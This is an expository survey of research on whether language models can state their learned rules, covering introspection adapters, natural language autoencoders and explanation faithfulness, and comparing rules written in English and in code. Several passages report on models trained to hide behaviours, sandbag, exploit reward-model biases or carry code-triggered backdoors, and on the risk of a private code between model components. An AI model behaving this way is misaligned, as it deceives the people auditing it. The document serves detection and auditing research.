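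In a harder version, the outputs came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-3.5 learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly, but when the researchers asked it to pick the right pair of functions from a list, it did poorly, though better than chance. A model can therefore learn a rule well enough to predict with it and still be unable to state it. These are old models, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so newer models may well do better still.

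In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behavior without being trained to do so. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues call this untrained ability unreliable, and it has become a baseline for methods that try to improve on it.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

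Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a small model, each with its own hidden topic. One version brought up basketball whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could add to any version, to make that version correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100.

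A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 general questions scored only 1.38, because the questions did not include the code that triggered the behavior. The adapter did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code, although it had not been trained on that kind of trigger.

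When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest that this may be a harder problem. To report the topic, a model only has to produce a variant of the behavior, but to report the code, it has to work backward from the behavior to the input that causes it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a decision rule. "Talks about basketball" gives the rule's result but not its condition, and without the condition, a user can't predict when the behavior will appear.

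The skill also did not transfer between the two tasks. A separate adapter, trained to summarize the news event behind 100 stories that a model had trained on, scored 4.22. But the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news events, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as simply asking the model.

Shenoy and colleagues broadened the skill by using a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and hundreds of fine-tuned versions with more varied behaviors, such as adding errors when a user asks for help with spelling. They also added a second stage of training that favored accurate reports over invented ones. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained to have concerning behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess them. An auditing agent questioned each model, used one special tool and submitted ten guesses.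 At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead is small, and allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than allowing only one.

As in the earlier work, the adapter's descriptions captured behaviors more readily than their conditions or causes. Nine of the test models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The method detected this compliance at least once in seven of the nine, but the descriptions never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model, a system that grades answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two without it, but its descriptions never included their shared aim of getting high grades.

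Another problem is that the adapter tends to attribute behaviors from its training examples to models that don't have them. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately hid their abilities, 33.0% of the answers reported behavior of this kind, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not hiding anything. This difference is useful to someone who collects many answers, but a single report is weak evidence that a model is hiding something.

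Some evidence suggests that the adapters draw on information the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, the researchers replaced the adapter with a single list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer. The list was the same for every fine-tuned version, yet it more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed list cannot contain the answer for each version, so the answers must come largely from the fine-tuned models.

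### Comparing a model with an outsider

None of these results shows that a model describes itself better than another model could after similar training. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behavior in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data could, and when the researchers changed the models' behavior, the models' predictions changed too.

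*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to what happens inside a model. The paper's privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same computations. In one test, the explainer had to predict how a model's output would change if researchers replaced one of its activations. In another, the model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what would happen without the hint. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

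| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The bottom row supports the worry about plausible explanations. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, but it mattered in about half.

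The gap between the first two rows supports the hypothesis, but for the hints the gap may have a simple cause. An explainer that began as a copy of Qwen3-8B can answer the question itself, and its answer is probably the one Qwen3-8B would give without the hint. Llama-3.1-8B has learned different things and would often answer differently. This helps the explainer predict Qwen3-8B's answers, but it works by running the rule again, so the explainer need not be able to put the rule into words.

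Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged how well each description matched an existing label, and they converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, scored 77. The score seems to depend on how similar the explainer's activations are to those of the model it describes, and a close relative can be similar enough to do as well as the model itself.

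Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores. However, its training labels came from the outside methods described earlier, so an explainer trained this way mostly learns to produce the kind of descriptions those methods give, more efficiently.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that does not need labels for what an activation means. The autoencoder turns an activation into English text and then turns the text back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the first, the text must have carried much of the information. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but uses a list of features instead of English text.

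The system has two parts, and both begin as copies of the model that the researchers want to understand.

The verbalizer receives an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The activation replaces one token in a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.

**The reconstructor** takes only the description as input and produces an activation, ĥ. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a simple learned transformation.

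Training reduces the loss L, which is the average squared distance between the two activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by gradually adjusting its weights. Because the verbalizer's output is words, the researchers train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and those that score better become more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions whose reconstructions are closer to h get higher rewards.

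The researchers report the results as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. For example, if V is 0.50 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A system that always predicted the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The loss does not require the text to make sense, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at a random point and lists the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. The warm start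 gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty helps keep the text readable. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty usually lowers the reward when a model's word choices drift from those of a reference version. The writing still got steadily worse. The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. The warm start may also have influenced the descriptions, which kept the style of Opus 4.5's lists throughout training. The researchers acknowledge that these lists introduce unknown biases.

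#### Editing a description

A description that allows a good reconstruction might still mention things that play no part in the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by editing descriptions and checking whether the output changed to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme.

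The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

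Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might have made that word more likely regardless of what the model had planned. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions without naming any number. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

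#### From descriptions to a faulty dataset

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the response began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language, while references to unrelated languages stayed near zero.

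The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

This is the most convincing use of the method because the data independently confirmed the guess. Each description covers one activation at one point in a text, and none stated a rule such as "answer in the language that the user probably speaks". The researchers had to infer the rule by reading many descriptions together.

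#### False details

Many of the descriptions contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives an example from the rhyming couplet, where a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean history, a description named a Korean historical source that the passage did not mention.

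Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. The share of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score (FVE) improved.

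Readers can catch these errors by comparing a description with the text, but they can't use the text to check statements about what the model is planning or how it interprets the situation, which are the kind they most want. The researchers therefore look for themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

#### Tests on models with hidden behavior

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter was tested on the same kind of model, but its descriptions never included the model's underlying aim. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder identified the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. However, descriptions from autoencoders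 for a later layer included some of the individual biases but not the reward model, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know beforehand which layer to use.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), an outside group, have since tested the open versions in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They first checked whether arithmetic on activations changes the descriptions in the expected way. In a typical analogy, they would add the activations for "king" and "woman", subtract the one for "man", and look for "queen" in the description. At the most informative position, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. The verbalizer's training included no such combinations, so this is good evidence that its descriptions reflect the activation and are not just plausible text.

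The group then used the method to find out what fine-tuning had changed. They took models that had learned to conceal a word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. At some positions in the prompt, the descriptions revealed the concealed word for most of the models. But the word "book" turned up in descriptions of nearly all the models, so finding it in the one that concealed "book" was weak evidence that the method had worked.

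Across all positions, the descriptions named the secret word 9.2% of the time for a set of test models based on Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on other secret words raised the rate to 35.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, the same kind of training raised it only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

An auditing agent examined three models that had learned to give harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. Its conclusions received an average grade of 2.7 out of 5 with the autoencoder, compared with 3.2 and 3.6 with two rival methods for reading activations. An agent that could only chat with the models averaged 1.8. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the autoencoder and the rival methods to the style of its descriptions, which tend to open with the genre and format of a text and mention its subject only in passing. The grading agent often mistook these recurring labels for the main finding.

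### Explaining a single answer

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it for one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patient comes from the same real dataset and differs in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure.

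The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation closes 9 of the 30 points between 70% and 100%, a gain of 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Part of the gap to 100% was unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness limited the gain to 78%, and the actual gain was 36%.

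Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This supports the idea that models have some privileged access to their reasons, but explanations from other models still produced gains of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge.

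Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

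GPT-5.2's explanation sounded like a general rule, but it fitted only the answer it accompanied. Even an accurate explanation of one answer may not apply to many others. "The patient's age was decisive" can help predict the model's answer for a patient who is ten years younger and otherwise the same, but it doesn't show how the model weighs age against chest pain or cholesterol in everyone else. The study deliberately used similar pairs, so it did not test whether an explanation holds across a whole dataset. To get a decision rule from such explanations, someone would have to collect many of them, propose a rule that covers them all and test it on new cases.

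## The case for writing the rule in symbols or code

Testing a rule on new cases requires deciding what it implies for each one, which English often leaves unclear. The phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the endpoints. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses this phrase as a sample description of a neuron and counts the endpoints, but adds that such explanations often need explanations of their own. If a neuron responds equally often to all four years, a verifier that leaves out the endpoints will give the description a recall of 0.50, even though the description is exactly right. Python removes the ambiguity, because `2000 <= year <= 2003` includes the endpoints and `2000 < year < 2003` excludes them.

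### Fixed meaning and exact execution

The descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL are often ambiguous. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks, and "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the words "related to". People can ask a speaker what such a phrase means, but nobody can do that for 300,000 stored descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* considers a stricter form of English as a remedy, but readers would need training to understand it, so the paper suggests that an existing programming language might be better.

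A fixed meaning matters most when a rule has several parts. Suppose a rule has five conditions that must all hold, and a verifier judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will judge all five correctly only 77% of the time. A computer running the rule as a program makes no such mistakes, however many conditions the rule has.

Mistakes are also easier to trace in a program, because a programmer can inspect the result of every step. When a language model applies a rule written as a sentence and gets a wrong answer, the rule may be wrong, or the model may have misread or ignored it. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's stated rule could be to separate spirals from other shapes while its answers depend on something else in the pictures. This doubt doesn't arise when a program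 makes the predictions itself. But a program written to describe another model can be as wrong about that model as a sentence can.

Programs also make it easy to compare rival rules, since a computer can run two of them on thousands of inputs and find one where they disagree. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to recover rules that an expert knows but cannot easily write down. A language model supplies candidate Python programs and a prior probability for each. The system then asks the expert for the correct output on informative inputs, and the answers shift probability toward the programs that agree with them. If every answer provides at least γ bits of information, the number of questions is at most a constant times

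(1/γ) × log(1/p)

where p is the prior probability of the correct program. For example, a prior of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, so at half a bit per answer the formula gives 40. On CodeARC, a set of tasks that involve recovering a hidden program from its inputs and outputs, the method beat an agent that used only a language model for most of the models tested. The largest gain was 22 percentage points.

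### Patterns without a short formula

The main objection to symbolic rules is that many patterns have no short formula over words or characters. "Great, another delay" is sarcastic, but none of its words marks it as sarcastic, and a reader has to know that people dislike delays to recognize the sarcasm. Whether a headline is surprising depends on what its readers expected. A program that captured either pattern would have to contain a lot of knowledge about people, and would probably be another neural network that nobody could read.

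Even people who favor programs find that some judgments are hard to code. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) usually write each hypothesis in both English and Python. They also built a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to work out which product they want. For this task they used a language model instead of Python, because a Python program can't generally decide whether a particular shampoo fits a customer's answer.

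English can also be short because it relies on what readers already know. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared rules that GPT-4 and people wrote for the same puzzles about colored grids. For one puzzle, a person wrote, in effect, that the object drops, any full row disappears, and whatever remains drops further. Anyone who has played Tetris understands this immediately. GPT-4 wrote a long list of conditions about individual cells and their neighbors, which was closer to code but much harder to follow.

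A program can leave the parts that are hard to code to a language model. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a method called Chain of Code, in which a program may contain a function that no one has written, such as `is_sarcastic(text)`, and the language model supplies its answers. The program still combines these answers exactly. The meaning of "sarcastic" depends on the language model, so some vagueness remains, but only within one function that people can test separately.

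*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that code is no worse than English. It treats code as English with the same content but less variation in wording, and proves the result for a simple class of linear models. The argument assumes that translation into code preserves the content, which is reasonable for algorithms but which critics doubt in cases like sarcasm.

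### Symbolic regression with English strings

Singh and colleagues are right to compare iPrompt's search to symbolic regression, which searches for an equation. Both methods look through a huge number of possible expressions, score each by how well it fits the data, and produce something people can read. Unlike fitting a straight line, these methods don't require anyone to choose the form of the answer in advance.

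An equation's score depends only on the equation and the data, because x₁ + x₂ gives 7 for 2 and 5 on any computer, whereas a sentence's score also depends on the model that follows it. The comparison therefore does not hold for scores. Given the correct instructions, a 20-billion-parameter model answered 76% of the arithmetic questions correctly. OPT answered only 13% correctly, far fewer than GPT-J, a model of about the same size.

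OPT did better with wrong instructions than with correct ones. It answered 19% of the questions with iPrompt's sentences, many of which were wrong, and 19% with AutoPrompt's garbled strings. A search that scored instructions with OPT could therefore rank nonsense above a correct instruction. This cannot happen in symbolic regression when the data has no errors, because no equation can fit better than the correct one.

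The comparison also understates what English can do. "Find a country's capital" is a good description of a dataset, but no equation turns the letters of "France" into "Paris". A program would need a table of countries and capitals, but the English description works without one because the model has already learned the capitals.

### Turning English hypotheses into programs

The fairest way to compare English and code is to test both on the same task. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) did this with 100 puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

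In the full method, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English, summarized them as eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each. The system ran the programs on the example grids and gave GPT-4 up to three chances to correct them.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes a hypothesis in English and applies it | 19% |
| GPT-4 applies a hypothesis written by a person | 19% |
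| GPT-4 writes programs without a hypothesis | 23% |
| GPT-4 writes hypotheses, then programs | 30% |
| GPT-4 writes programs for a person's hypothesis | 45% |

The most informative comparison is between the two rows with hypotheses written by people. GPT-4 solved 19% of the puzzles when it applied these hypotheses itself, and 45% when it turned them into programs. Part of this difference came from testing, because the system could choose the best of eight programs and have GPT-4 correct them, while GPT-4 had no such help when it applied a hypothesis directly. Without the corrections, the programs solved 38%. But code has an advantage partly because it makes a rule easy to test on known examples.

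The table is weaker evidence that writing a hypothesis first improves the programs. Without corrections, the full method solved 24% of the puzzles, about the same as the 23% for programs alone, which apparently had no corrections either. The evidence is stronger on two other sets of tasks. On rules for transforming lists of numbers, 64 programs based on hypotheses solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 59% for 64 programs written without them. On one-dimensional versions of the ARC puzzles, the figures were 73% and 61%. On string-editing tasks like those in spreadsheets, both approaches solved 94%.

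Vague wording caused some of the failures. In one puzzle, a person's hypothesis mentioned a "color pattern on the left side". GPT-4 took this to mean the first three columns and wrote the wrong program. GPT-4's own hypothesis mentioned a 3×3 colored square instead, and led to the correct program.

Qiu and colleagues tested more directly whether GPT-4 could apply its own rules. In one set of tasks, GPT-4 wrote grammar rules for translating commands in made-up words into sequences of colors. Conventional software that applied these rules got every test command right on 85% of the tasks, while GPT-4 applying the same rules did so on almost none. The rules were already symbolic rather than in vague English, so even a precise rule can give unreliable results if the system applying it is unreliable.

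The researchers also tested rules on longer lists and larger grids than those in the examples. Accuracy usually fell less when software applied an explicit rule than when GPT-4 answered directly. But on ordinary grid puzzles, direct answers were right for 33% of the test grids and explicit rules for only 19%, so GPT-4 could apparently continue some patterns that it could not state.

Requiring a rule to fit every example can also reduce accuracy. Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, cite another of Qiu and colleagues' results, in which corrupting one of eight examples reduced accuracy on the list tasks from 71% to 51%. GPT-4 tended to add exceptions for examples that didn't fit its rule. For example, it changed "Remove the value 2" to a rule that removed 6 if the list contained it and otherwise removed 2.

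These results come from a 2023 model, and newer models are much better at following rules and writing programs. More recent work still finds it useful to combine natural language with code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues modeled how people learn 250 rules for transforming lists. A language model that proposed five hypotheses at a time, in English and Python, matched people's accuracy better than an older system that searched up to 500,000 programs. The study measured similarity to people, not the highest possible accuracy, but it shows how much a language model can narrow the search for a program.

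### The same pictures in English and code

Langenfeld and colleagues compared the two forms on Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from 1970. Each has six pictures that follow a rule, such as "has a smooth border", and six that do not. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct rule and five labeled pictures of each kind, then tested it on the remaining pair. The model either reasoned about the new pictures in English or wrote programs to classify them. In a combined version, it used the programs if they classified at least 90% of the labeled pictures correctly, and English otherwise.

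| Type of problem | English | Programs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| Numbers | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| Size | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Similarity | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Spatial relations | 74% | 79% | 82% |
| All | 84% | 82% | 87% |

Programs did better on similarity and spatial relations, which are often geometric. They did poorly on numbers, even though computers count perfectly. The program first has to decide what to count, and in many of these problems each picture divides into parts differently.

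The programs also needed numbers that the English rules left out. People can easily tell elongated shapes from compact ones without choosing an exact boundary, but a program needs one. The researchers had Claude suggest a range, then used an automatic search to find the value that best separated the labeled pictures.

The advantage of programs depended on the model. GPT-4o did worse with programs on every type of problem, probably because it was worse at writing them. The combined method helped both models when they had to find the rules themselves. Claude solved 51 of 99 problems with it and 44 without it. People solve about 47 on average.

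### Learning logical rules from text

Inductive logic programming is an older way to learn symbolic rules. A solver receives facts, such as "shoe 1 is leather", together with positive and negative examples, and searches for logical rules that separate them. Normally an expert has to choose the vocabulary, such as "is leather" or "touches". Yang and colleagues had language models do this instead. One agent proposes a vocabulary after reading some of the texts, another criticizes it, and a third translates every text into facts. The solver then chooses the rules with the lowest total cost:

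cost = size of the program + false positives + false negatives

This formula lets the solver tolerate mislabeled examples. A longer program scores better only if it removes more mistakes than it adds length, so the solver usually won't add an exception for a single wrong label.

The researchers tested the method on descriptions of shoes, which were either suitable for business or not, and on scenes from Zendo, a game in which players guess a hidden rule about arrangements of colored pieces. The shoe rules concern one object at a time, while a Zendo rule might require a small blue piece to touch a red one. They compared the method with Python rules from Qiu and colleagues' procedure and with English rules from HypoGeniC, which the language model also had to apply. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

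| Language model | Shoes: logic | Shoes: Python | Shoes: English | Zendo: logic | Zendo: Python | Zendo: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 97% | 52% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 98% | 75% | 81% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 95% | 70% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | Failed | 83% | 80% | Failed | 47% |

Python was the best method on shoes but close to chance on Zendo. It had an advantage on both tasks because it received structured data, while the other two methods worked from text. Its poor Zendo results must come from the search, since Python can express any of these logical rules. GPT-4o and the other models had to guess a program and revise it, while the logic solver searched systematically through combinations of facts.

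Another reason the results favor logic is that the researchers generated every label from logical rules and wrote the texts from templates. Sarcasm and surprising headlines may not follow a logical rule. The tests were also small, with about 20 new examples in each of three datasets, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Rules in English were less accurate than rules in logic in all eight comparisons, but with GPT-4o on Zendo the gap was only three points.

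### A restricted language for features

A compromise is to restrict the form of a description but still allow ordinary concepts inside it. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed a small language of this kind for the features of sparse autoencoders, after examining thousands of features by hand. It has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact text "color".
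- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches members of the category, such as "red" and "blue".

These elements can follow one another, appear as alternatives or apply only in a certain context. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that responds to a politician's last name after a title.

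The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 in both this language and English, then tested both kinds with methods such as detection and fuzzing. The restricted descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones, although GPT-4o-mini had learned the language only from a short definition and a few examples.

Descriptions in the restricted language were also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of text, its descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time in the restricted language, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used English. This consistency makes it easier to notice when two features do the same thing. But the test counted only identical descriptions as a match, so part of the advantage comes from the restricted language having fewer ways to phrase the same idea.

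Boggust and colleagues then asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of 12 features and write, for each one, three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The experts did as well or better with the restricted language on nine features. For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who read the restricted description included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who read the English version thought any evening time would activate it. English was better when its extra words were useful. The restricted description of one feature was just `[:field days of the week:]`, and many people wrote single words like "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English version led people to write longer phrases, which worked better.

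The restricted language fixes how the parts of a description combine, but not what every part means. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that responds to names like Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect it to respond to "guitarist" too. Even the simplest element is ambiguous, because the language doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit".

### When a language model does the arithmetic

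Numerical tasks show most clearly what happens when a language model has to carry out a rule. In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, one language model uses a text to make predictions, and another reads the mistakes and rewrites the text. In one experiment, the data followed y = 3x + 4 with random noise. Llama-3 70B began with a text that said only that the task was to predict one number from another. After 15 steps, the text described a linear model with "a scaling factor of 3.34 and a bias term of 3.28" and included the equation y = 3.34x + 3.28.

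The equation is the useful part of this text, but it isn't especially accurate. When x is 0, it gives 3.28 instead of 4. A standard least-squares fit to the same number of points would typically miss by about 0.2.

Sometimes the text could not serve as a rule. On an image task, the model described a two-layer neural network without giving any of its weights. On data that followed a curve, it once chose a straight line and only adjusted that line for the rest of the run.

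Even a correct formula is little use if the model cannot calculate with it. Llama-3 70B calculated sin(x) accurately only when x was between about −2 and 2. Calculation errors also disrupt learning, because a wrong prediction may come from a bad rule or from bad arithmetic, so the researchers let the model run Python. The table shows the mean squared error on data that followed y = sin(x) + 2, after training on values of x from −3 to 3. Both versions of Llama-3 were given a hint that the data was periodic.

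| Method | x from −3 to 3 | x from −6 to −3 and from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.74 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3 70B with Python | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The error that remained with Python is about what rounding the answers to two decimal places would produce. A computer also executes the neural network exactly, yet the network's error was about 80 times larger outside the range of its training data. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs therefore requires a rule of the right form as well as exact execution, and here the hint that the data was periodic helped to provide that form.

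The same work shows how a language model fills in what a vague sentence leaves out. Llama-3 70B predicted a line with a slope of about 1 when given only the description "a linear relationship with a positive slope". When the text gave a range of possible slopes, the model used roughly the middle. Another model might make different choices, and the same sentence would then represent a different function.

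But changing the style of a precise text made little difference. When the researchers rewrote the equation y = 3.34x + 3.28 in ordinary words, as a poem and in Literary Chinese, the average predictions stayed accurate, though the poem and the Literary Chinese version gave slightly more variable results. GPT-4o calculated the sine function more accurately from a description in words than from the formula, so English can be easier than symbols for a language model to carry out without a calculator.

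### How the forms compare

The table compares the three forms. The restricted language is that of Boggust and colleagues, and "code" includes logical rules.

| | English | Restricted language | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | No. Readers may disagree about endpoints, categories or missing numbers. | Partly. The way parts combine is fixed, but categories such as "musician" still depend on the reader. | Yes, unless the program calls a language model. |
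| Range of concepts | Widest. It includes sarcasm, surprise and anything else that readers recognize. | Wide for words and categories in text, but awkward for patterns that mix many unrelated things. | Best for arithmetic, geometry and exact text. Many everyday concepts have no short program. |
| Ease of checking | Needs a verifier, whose mistakes can look like mistakes in the description. | Still needs a verifier for categories, but duplicate descriptions are easier to find. | A computer can test it on many examples and find inputs where two rules disagree. |
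| Behavior on unfamiliar inputs | Can cover new wordings of a familiar idea, but a language model may make more mistakes in unfamiliar calculations. | Exact text should match reliably, while new members of a category depend on the reader. | Applies the same rule everywhere, which helps only if the rule still holds there. |

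## Whether a good predictive score shows that a description is faithful

Search methods keep the sentence that best predicts the output, but readers usually want to know what causes the output. A sentence can predict well without naming the cause if it describes something that tends to occur with it, as anger does with food poisoning in restaurant reviews. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation understandable) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goals). A readable and persuasive explanation can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

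Supporters of predictive scoring can reply that a false description must lead to a wrong prediction somewhere, so enough testing will expose it. The dispute is therefore mostly about which texts a test includes and whether the testers change something and watch the result.

### An audit of high-scoring descriptions

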